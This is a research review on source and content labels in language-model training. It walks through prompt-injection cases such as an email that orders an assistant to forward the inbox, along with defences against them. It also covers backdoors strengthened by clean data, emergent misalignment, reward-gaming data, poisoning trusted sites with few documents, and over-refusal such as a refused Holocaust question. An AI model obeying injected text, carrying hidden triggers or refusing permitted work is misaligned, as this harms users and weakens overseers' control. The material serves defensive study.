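Tests of whether models trust named sources normally use accurate labels. But if the label is ordinary text, an attacker can forge it as easily as they can write the text below it. Even a genuine label can fail, because enough contrary text will outweigh it if the model treats it as one clue among many.

A forged label misstates the source. For example, someone could post a miracle cure on a forum and type the address of a medical journal above it. A model that learned from labels placed above the text might continue the post as if the journal had published it.

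Contrary context can outweigh a true label. A developer might set a Wikipedia label, and a user might then fill the conversation with abuse until the model replies in kind. Suppose the model treats the label as 99 to 1 evidence for Wikipedia. Four sentences that are each four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia together provide 256 to 1 evidence for Reddit, which outweighs the label.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the user only wanted the model to read. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that opens a message about meeting at 10 am. The message also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and the assistant obeys. The attacker doesn't need a forged label for this, though one may help.

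### When a label protects a model

A label can protect a model only if the system around the model sets it, the text cannot change it, and the model relies on it when the label and the text conflict.

Setting the label correctly can be difficult. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around coding agents sometimes presents text from an outside file to the model as if the user had written it.

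Chat models already receive labels of a sort, in the form of special tokens that mark each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser. Careful software stops outsiders from inserting these tokens. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on them. They put identical web passages between the tokens for each role and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from a model's activations. They then applied the classifiers to real user messages placed between the tokens for tool output.

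Across four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user and at most 20% of coming from a tool, even though the markers correctly labeled them as tool output. The text's style therefore influenced the models more than the markers did.

Simply stating that text came from the user also shifted the activations. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the activations least resembled those for user text and 70% when they most resembled them. This is only a correlation, but a different experiment suggests a causal link. When Ye and colleagues reworded attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

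A web address at the top of a page is probably a weaker signal than these markers, because addresses also appear throughout ordinary text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

### Earlier ways to separate instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so callers could use it to call for free. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by giving the control signals their own channel.

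StruQ applies part of this idea to language models. Reserved tokens separate the developer's instructions from the data, and a filter removes any imitation of those tokens from the data before the model receives it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned base models to ignore instructions that appear in the data. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the strongest automated attack succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Because the filter prevents attackers from forging the reserved tokens, most of these successes probably came from text that the model obeyed even though it was correctly labeled as data.

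Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer above the user, and the user above web pages and other tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to ignore it or refuse to respond. This improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model also refused some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels.

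A marker at the start of a message can lose its influence as the message goes on, so *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) marks every token. A network represents each token as a list of numbers. ASIDE leaves the list unchanged for instructions, but for data it takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). The same word therefore has a different representation in data than in instructions, and no wording can undo the rotation.

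The researchers fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. On one test of injected text, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, against 14.7% for models that had special tokens and a written explanation of which part was data. On a harder test, the rates were 28.1% and 45.6%. An earlier method that adds a learned offset to data tokens did little better than the special tokens, so how the network receives the label matters.

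*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a network cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents instructions and data in the same space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not apply to networks whose architecture enforces this separation.

### A control channel the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues built one such architecture, which has a separate control channel. An encoder as deep and wide as the part that writes text reads the labels. The writing part can look up the encoder's output at every layer, but no information flows back, so nothing the model reads or writes can change how the encoder represents a label.

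The labels describe the content of the text that follows, not its source. To avoid choosing them by hand, Castillo and colleagues took them from the internal activations of a second model, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder breaks such activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or style.

The autoencoder provided 65,536 features. The researchers dropped those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that together best covered the training text. This gave 844 units, which combine 7,208 of the original features.

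Training then follows these steps:

1. Cut each document into segments of roughly 256 tokens.
2. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, replace the continuation with one from elsewhere in the corpus. This is the splicing.
3. Run each segment through Gemma on its own and record which units are active.
4. Give the encoder some of the most active units, about a dozen on average, and a similar number of inactive ones. The inactive ones indicate what the segment does not contain. After a splice, they are units that would have been active in the original continuation.
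5. Train the model to predict the segment from the preceding text and these labels, and also to predict the labels of the next segment.

The last step lets the model work when nobody sets a label. The model predicts labels for the next segment, feeds them to its own encoder and continues writing. An operator can replace some or all of these labels.

Post-training could easily have taught the model to ignore the channel, as tuning on uninformative labels weakened the effect of country labels in *MAPLE*. Castillo and colleagues therefore included 361,000 conversations in which another model wrote the reply around an unrelated concept. The labels came from the finished reply, so they remained useful for predicting it.

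### Why the model learns to use the channel

As with source labels, the model gains from reading these labels only what they add to the preceding text. With H for entropy, or average unpredictability, this is

I(next text; labels | context) = H(next text | context) − H(next text | context, labels)

The labels are certain to be informative because the researchers compute them from the text the model has to predict, deliberately giving the model limited information about that text in advance.

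Splicing makes the information leaked by the labels more useful for predicting the next segment. If the context leaves eight equally likely subjects (3 bits of uncertainty) and the labels narrow them to two (1 bit), the labels provide 2 bits of information. If a splice makes 64 subjects equally likely (6 bits) and the labels still narrow them to two, they provide 5 bits. A model that ignored this information would predict badly at every splice.

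A web address becomes less informative as the page reveals its own source, whereas the control channel adds new information with every segment. In smaller models, splicing made steering about 12% stronger without making the text less fluent. It did not noticeably change resistance to attack, so the evidence supports using splicing to strengthen labels, but not as a defence in itself.

When the model predicts its own labels, they contain no information beyond the context, so they don't improve its predictions. Whoever writes the context can also influence the labels, which leaves the model still partly open to manipulation. Castillo and colleagues expect that an attacker would need access to the model's internals to exploit this, but they did not test it. The labels are therefore most secure when the operator sets them.

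### Steering under attack

The main tests measured whether an operator could make a reply reflect a chosen concept, such as connections in electrical circuits, while still answering an unrelated question. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, and separately for fluency and instruction-following. Human raters gave the same concept score as the judge 60% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

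Castillo and colleagues turned concepts into labels in two ways. One compares the active units in 72 texts that express the concept with those in 72 texts that don't. The other finds units whose descriptions are similar to a one-sentence description of the concept, with a learned correction. Without attacks, the first method scored 1.31, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.19 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.21 on SmolLM3-3B. The first method's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Both prompted models had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 20 times as many as the new model, and wrote more fluently.

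The researchers also built two baselines from Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. They fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations but put the concept in the prompt, either as an instruction or as a list of labels.

An automated attacker then added text to each request to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. The table shows average concept scores for 50 concepts after the attacker had tried up to eight versions of the text.

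| Method | Before attack | After attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control channel, labels from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Control channel, labels from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Pythia, trained to follow an instruction in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Pythia, trained to follow a list of labels in the prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, instruction in the prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
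| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

The low figures for Qwen and SmolLM3 make the advantage of a separate channel look larger than it is. The operator's instruction and the attacker's text were both in the user's message, so neither had more authority. A model that follows the later of two conflicting requests from the same user is behaving reasonably. A fairer baseline would have used a model trained to prioritize developer messages and put the operator's instruction in one.

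The Pythia baseline with an instruction kept almost as large a share of its score as the control channel did, and it still had the highest score after the attack. Training on the right conversations can therefore provide much of the resistance to this attack without a separate channel.

The channel resisted stronger attacks better than the Pythia baseline did. In the first attack, a small model learned by trial and error to write attacks on one concept at a time. It stopped the steering on 2 of the 37 concepts that the channel had steered successfully with labels from examples, compared with 21 of 47 for the Pythia baseline. In the second, the attacker could see the model's gradients and add artificial inputs that match no real word. The channel kept 81% of its score (1.30 to 1.06), while the Pythia baseline kept 33% (1.66 to 0.56).

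In these tests, the operator's labels replaced all the labels the model would have predicted for its reply, which was a fair test of a channel the operator fully controls. A developer who only wants to nudge the model would let it predict some of the labels itself, and the attacks did not cover that setting.

### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia was pretrained on different text, so comparing the larger models does not show how much the architecture contributes. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a version with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same text and post-training conversations. Labels from examples gave a concept score of 1.25 to 1.50 after each of the four attacks on the input, while no steering method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83 after any attack.

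The two models kept about the same share of their scores under attack, and the ordinary model started with weaker steering. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the channel gives stronger control before and after an attack, but not that an attack removes a smaller fraction of that control.

It also lacks the baseline that did best among the larger models, an ordinary model trained with the concept in its prompts. The ordinary 400-million-parameter model trained on the steered replies without the concept in its prompts, so it could not learn to follow a request for that concept. Adding the missing baseline would have shown how much of the channel's advantage remains when both models learn what the steering signal means.

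### Costs and limits

The large model scored somewhat below the Pythia model on most general tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored 35.0% against Pythia's 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to making nearly ten passes over the same 54 billion training tokens. But repetition cannot easily explain the gap between the smaller models, which repeated their text to a similar degree. The version with the channel scored 20.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the ordinary model scored 30.0%. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working code, the version with the channel scored 1.2% and the ordinary model 10.4%. Part of the reason may be that the encoder uses parameters that an ordinary model could devote to writing text.

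Labelling also takes a lot of compute. It took only 5% to 10% of the compute for the large model because the researchers reused each labelled text many times. Without repetition, labelling a training set of the same length would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The higher figure is more relevant to most developers, who prefer fresh text.

The channel offers little protection if an attacker can alter the model's internals. When an attack wrote directly into 14 of the network's layers, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Another attack subtracted the concept's direction from the activations and removed up to 39% of the score while the text remained reasonably fluent. That reduction was about average for the steering methods the researchers compared. Anyone who has a model's weights can carry out these attacks, so a control channel suits a model that the developer runs on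 its own servers.

The tests also measured whether a concept appeared in the reply, not whether the model would help with a crime or leak private data. Preventing harm often means keeping a concept out of the reply. Castillo and colleagues could steer the model away from a concept by reversing the labels fitted from examples. But when they described in a sentence what to avoid, the model wrote about it more. An operator who typed "no medical advice" into such a system might therefore get more medical advice.

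A model can't tell from content labels which text it may obey. An operator can use them to set the subject of a reply, but if an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model needs a label for the email's origin to judge whether it may follow that instruction.

### Marking the origin of every token

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes Provenance-Aware Transformers, which attach such a label to every token. The surrounding software assigns each token to one of four groups: the developer's instructions, the model's own output, the user's input and other trusted text, or untrusted outside material. The network then adds a learned signal for that group to the token, and a separate learned scale keeps the signal from fading as it passes through the network.

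The main defence is in the attention mechanism. Normally, how much one token draws on another depends on how well their contents match. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two groups:

attention score = content match + B(group of the reading token, group of the token it reads)

B starts as a large negative number when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted material, and as zero for every other pair. Training then adjusts it. The network converts scores to weights exponentially, so a value of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight to 0.7% of an equally relevant trusted token's. An attacker can change how well the content matches but not B, because the software assigns tokens to groups.

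The researchers added these parts to four released models and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples without them. Both versions had attack success rates below 1% on attacks like those in training. The table shows the rates on the largest of three unseen sets, which used different tasks and styles of attack.

| Base model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Provenance-aware |
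|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

On the other two unseen sets, no attack succeeded against any provenance-aware model, while up to 10% succeeded against models with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also optimised attacks using full access to the Llama model. Under 2% of these succeeded, compared with about half without a defence.

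Almost all of this protection depends on the attention term. When the researchers set B to zero in the finished models, attacks on one unseen set succeeded 89.7% to 98.3% of the time, more often than on the original models. This shows that the remaining label signal provided little protection by itself. However, the test is harsh because the networks had learned to depend on the term, and models trained without it did much better.

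The network achieves the near-zero rates by suppressing everything in the untrusted group, including harmless facts. In the training data, Zhang and colleagues assigned only the injected words to that group and treated the surrounding document as trusted. A real email program can detect that a message came from outside but not which sentence is an attack. If it marks the whole message as untrusted, the assistant may be unable to summarise it, but if it marks the message as trusted, the defence does not apply.

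The test of general usefulness could not reveal this problem because it used ordinary requests without outside documents. On that test, judges preferred the modified models to the originals between 43% and 61% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. A more informative test would use questions that the model can answer only by reading a document whose whole text is marked as untrusted.

Any system that accepts outside facts can also accept false ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that bad data can mislead an agent even if it follows no outside instructions. An invoice that lists an attacker's account number contains no command, but an assistant that pays it still sends the attacker the money. Preventing this requires judging whether to believe the source, which separating instructions from data cannot do.

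### Whether the protection has to start in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues added their labels after pretraining, by fine-tuning models that could already follow instructions. The first stage of fine-tuning used about 105,000 ordinary examples to teach the models to work with the new parts, and the second used about 60,000 examples to teach them to ignore untrusted text. Skipping the first stage barely changed the attack success rates but made the models much less useful. StruQ, ASIDE and the instruction hierarchy also rely on training after pretraining.

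Developers therefore don't need labelled pretraining to get strong resistance to the injections in these tests. They also have a practical reason to wait, because ordinary web text does not indicate which tokens are instructions and which are data, as Zverev and colleagues note. A web address shows where a page came from, but pretraining on that page involves no user whose instructions the model could confuse with the page's contents.

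Pretraining might still make the distinction more robust or less damaging to the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues say their design would work from the first training step, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

The case for starting during pretraining is stronger for the hundreds of content labels that Castillo and colleagues use, because a model has to learn what each one implies for many kinds of text. But their experiments changed the architecture and the timing together. Castillo and colleagues did not add the same encoder to a model that was already pretrained, although they cite a design that gives developer instructions a separate channel into a network whose pretrained parameters stay fixed. Their model's advantage over Pythia under strong attacks could therefore come from the separate channel, from learning to use it during pretraining, or from both.

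## Labels as switches for unwanted behaviour and as carriers of bias

A model that learns to write good text under one label usually also learns to write bad text under another. Korbak and colleagues' models learned what follows the "good" token and what follows the "bad" token in the same training run. Suppose 2% of a corpus is abusive. A well-trained model without labels would write abuse about 2% of the time. If a perfect scorer labelled the whole corpus, a well-trained model would never write abuse under the "good" token and would always write it under the "bad" one. Source labels separate text less sharply, but putting 4chan's address in the prompt still made the MeCo model slightly worse at answering questions.

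People can deliberately elicit the bad text by supplying its label. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this if the label is a reserved token, but it can't stop anyone from typing a web address or an English phrase. Once a developer releases the model's weights, anyone can feed it any token, so even reserved tokens can't be blocked. Prompts that resemble the label can also elicit bad text by accident.

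### How clean data can create a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean training data can unexpectedly strengthen a backdoor.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Removing the names from the training data eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

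The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. In the poisoned examples, an assistant gamed the test that graded its work, under a prompt that allowed this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%. These are the highest rates during each run, so the final models may have been somewhat less misaligned.

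Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can attribute the trait to either, and attributing it to the task requires a smaller change. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the trait that then appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

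L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 closely matched clean examples and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 3%.

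A label that appears on every bad text and on no similar good text is the kind of trigger this model describes. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising source-identifying tags before mixing data, though they did not test this. Labelled pretraining instead adds such tags. Clarke and colleagues' results also mean that a developer can't establish that a batch of data is safe by training on only that batch.

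### Ordinary prompts that act as triggers

A model fine-tuned only on insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in good data can seem to remove this misbehaviour but leave a model that still misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from the training data.

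In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

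Later training can remove most of this. When Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 good conversations, the rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. That is still about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, and a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss it.

Deployed models also respond to accidental cues. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to patterns in the training data that developers never intended, such as a style of question that usually came with one kind of answer. They built one tool that searches for these failures from outside a model and another that traces them to training data. They could use the tracing tool only on Tülu 3, an open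 model whose post-training data is public, so outsiders cannot yet confirm the explanation for commercial models.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use conditional behaviour to contain a bad trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took training examples that showed an unwanted trait, added a prompt requesting that trait, and then left the prompt out when using the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

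Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.1% without the prompt and 90% with it. The pressure on the word's score is proportional to one minus the word's probability, which is 0.999 without the prompt and 0.1 with it. The prompt therefore removes about nine tenths of the pressure.

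This only works if the prompt already means something to the model. On the insecure-code data, Tan and colleagues found that descriptions of the bad behaviour prevented most emergent misalignment, but a meaningless string did not. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts that draw out the behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare prompts without training a model with each one.

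Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a model can tie everything it learns to a fixed training prompt, including the traits the developer wants. This may explain part of the benefit of inoculation prompting. Rewording the prompt across training examples can restore the wanted traits in normal use, but it also restores some of the unwanted ones.

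Inoculation also seems to work regardless of the AI-related text in a model's pretraining data. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Only two of the three had been through alignment pretraining.

The inoculation prompt can become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, with and without the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most runs, but restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona, but less often. Results varied widely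 between runs, and a different inoculation prompt confined the persona much better.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger in *Don't Inoculate Everything* by using examples known to be free of the bad trait. These examples were only 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The bad trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six set-ups. Mislabelling bad examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while mislabelling clean examples as bad made little difference.

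### Labels that users cannot type

An English inoculation prompt is easy to type, so Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced it with an invented word. They first taught a model the word's meaning using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait, changing only the numbers that represent the word. They then used the word as the label in fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment.

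The method worked best on reckless advice about sports. Typing an English label made a Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with that label, but only 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the invented word. On sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts made the model noticeably more dangerous than the original model. But the method failed to contain sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

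The bad behaviour is only hidden, and it returned when Africa and Holmes put the word back. An automated search with access to the weights also found prompts that restored much of it in two of the three models. The method can therefore protect a model that users reach only through a provider's software, but not one whose weights are public.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, intervened at a stage closer to pretraining. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave when a "quarantine" token is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

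| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misalignment, but the ordinary English word "quarantine" undid nearly all of the benefit. The method did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting. It worked poorly in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Using six times as many documents made it less effective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the examples of misbehaviour then outweighed the statement that misbehaviour belonged only in quarantine.

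A marker can also control access to dangerous knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) resumed next-token training of finished models on text with a special token before hazardous sentences about biology. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse them without it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, correct answers to hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average score on other subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse cut correct answers to hazardous questions to 1.9% but also lowered the average score on other subjects to 47.9%.

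Typing the token into a question did not unlock the answers, probably because during fine-tuning the token had appeared in the model's own replies, where users cannot write. The refusal rate was 88.8% with the typed token and 86.3% without it. Leaving the token out of the public vocabulary raised the rate to 97.3%. Lee and colleagues do not claim to protect a model whose weights are public. For such a model, removing the most dangerous text before training is still safer.

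### What a pretraining test would need

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and Lee and colleagues did not try marking text from the start. Dubiński and colleagues argue that their findings are relevant to pretraining because any bad examples in pretraining data are also mixed with much more good text.

Pretraining may give different results for two reasons. The regression model assumes that training starts from a model whose settled behaviour resists change, whereas pretraining starts from random parameters. A common label also covers far more text than these experiments used, and with 50,000 or more poisoned lists, one model learned the German backdoor without any clean data. Contrast may therefore matter most for rare labels.

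A direct test would pretrain three models on the same text: one with harm tags on the harmful documents, one with the same number of tags on random documents, and one with no tags. After identical post-training, researchers would compare the models' behaviour when given the exact tag, similar wording, the opposite instruction or no cue. They would also need to vary how closely the untagged text resembles the tagged text, and to repeat the runs because results varied so much in fine-tuning experiments. As a first check, they could use the released MeCo and SafeLM models to test whether phrases resembling those models' labels have unexpected effects, without pretraining new models.

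### Scorers that penalise dialects and groups

The label may also be wrong, and its errors harm some groups more than others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Google's Perspective API flagged tweets in African-American English as toxic more often than tweets in white-aligned English. Filtering training data by the API's scores made the resulting model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially African-American English and text about women and ethnic minorities.

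The scorer's mistakes also distorted the evaluation. Of the filtered model's outputs that scored as toxic, 30.2% contained the word "gay". On prompts from the two sets of tweets, the scorer rated the filtered model's outputs as more toxic when the prompts were in African-American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both sets.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other ways of reducing toxicity. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless white-aligned tweets but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They trace the bias to the scorers' training data, in which annotators misjudged unfamiliar dialect and many of the toxic comments attacked minorities. They expect models that use control codes, such as CTRL, to have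 the same problem.

Labels can pass a scorer's bias on to the model. Suppose 1% of harmless sentences are in a minority dialect, and a scorer wrongly flags 20% of these but only 5% of the rest. The dialect then makes up 0.84% of the harmless text labelled "good" and 3.9% of the harmless text labelled "bad". The model still trains on the flagged sentences, which is an advantage over filtering, but it learns to associate the dialect with bad text. A method such as Safe Beam Search could then discard harmless answers because of their dialect.

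More recent methods can make similar mistakes. Lee and colleagues marked hazardous sentences by their similarity to two sets of keywords, which they acknowledge is a rough measure. Murray and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate question about the Holocaust, apparently because it resembled forbidden requests. Inoculation may make this worse, because the unequal effects of its labelling errors give developers a reason to flag anything doubtful. This could do little damage on average but still hurt people whose harmless writing the scorer often flags.

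Correcting the labels before training is probably better than repairing the model afterwards. Zhou, Sap and colleagues found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) that relabelling biased data worked better than trying to remove bias from a toxicity detector trained on it. A developer could have speakers of each dialect check a sample of flagged and unflagged text, then compare how often the scorer wrongly flags text in each dialect.

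### False text under a trusted name

An accurate source label can still lead a model to favour a false claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, for example, favoured a source with a good record even when that source was wrong. If real site names work the same way, a model would be more likely to accept a respected site's errors and less likely to accept true claims from sites with a poor record.

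Someone who plants a false claim on a trusted site would benefit from the site's reputation. A model given only the site's name would give the planted claim as much weight as a true one, even if that weight were well calibrated to the site's overall accuracy. Adding ten false pages to a site with 10,000 would lower its accuracy only from 95% to 94.9%, so the attack would be very hard to detect from that figure.

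A small number of documents can affect a model's behaviour even when the corpus is large. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. That result concerns behaviour set off by a trigger, and planting a general false belief may take more documents.

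An attacker who owns a whole site would not need to rely on anyone else's reputation. If every site has its own label, all the attacker's pages carry a distinctive one, and similar pages on other sites provide the kind of contrast that strengthened the trigger in fine-tuning. Giving all small sites a shared label, as one of the MeCo runs did, would remove the attacker's advantage but also some of the gain in learning.

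Shared labels would not protect the large sites. For those sites, developers could leave out very recent edits, which moderators have had little time to check, and compare a sample of each site's claims on each subject with independent sources.

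## The case that labelled pretraining could align more capable models

Developers can check a short program or an email summary, but a model's long research plan is much harder to check when it draws on knowledge they lack. They therefore can't rely on catching every bad answer. Some researchers hope labels would help, because the model would learn throughout pretraining which conduct it should understand but not imitate.

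Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, developed this idea after reading about Korbak and colleagues' control tokens. "P(DOOM)" is slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Dearnaley proposes using a classifier to put tags around every training sentence in which the writer deceives someone or encourages deceit. When people use the model, the developer sets the opening tag's probability to zero, so the model can't start a passage that it would mark as deceitful. Other tags would cover power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy.

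In the theoretical paper *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of documents. They ask which conditions, such as a web address and a date, would lead it to predict useful work by trustworthy people.

Together, these works suggest an argument with five premises:

1. A capable model has to learn about deceit and harm.
2. Labels can keep that knowledge apart from the model's conduct.
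3. The developer can fix the label when people use the model.
4. The labels cover the traits that would make a capable model dangerous.
5. The separation survives post-training and holds as models become more capable.

The conclusion needs all five. Someone who gave each an independent 80% chance of being true should give the whole argument only about 33%.

### Knowing about deceit without practising it

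Language models need information about lying to recognise scams, summarise fraud trials and write detective stories. Lies and discussions of lying also appear throughout ordinary writing, so a filter can't remove them the way it can remove a few thousand virology papers. Post-training doesn't remove the ability to lie either. In *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, Dearnaley reports that ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower, placed it in Antarctica.

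A developer might still remove the specific knowledge that a model would need to deceive its overseers. *Alignment Pretraining* removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, 9.3% of its pretraining data. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The paper suggests that filtering may remain important for details of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning. So a model can probably do without some knowledge of AI misconduct, but it will still learn about deceit from human examples, and a very capable model might infer the rest.

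The best evidence that labels can separate knowledge from conduct is the fall in toxicity when Korbak and colleagues conditioned their model on a "good" token. Deceit is harder to separate, because people use the same knowledge to tell lies and to expose them. Dearnaley therefore wants the classifier to tag sentences that deceive but not sentences that warn of deceit. A model prevented from generating the tag could then still tell a user that an email is not really from a bank.

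But tagging single sentences won't catch every lie. A car seller who lists every repair except the one after a flood may write only true sentences. If the classifier scores them one at a time, it will tag none. If it tags the whole advertisement, it will also mark many honest statements as deceitful. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked better than labelling documents, but they studied faults that usually show up within a single sentence or line of code.

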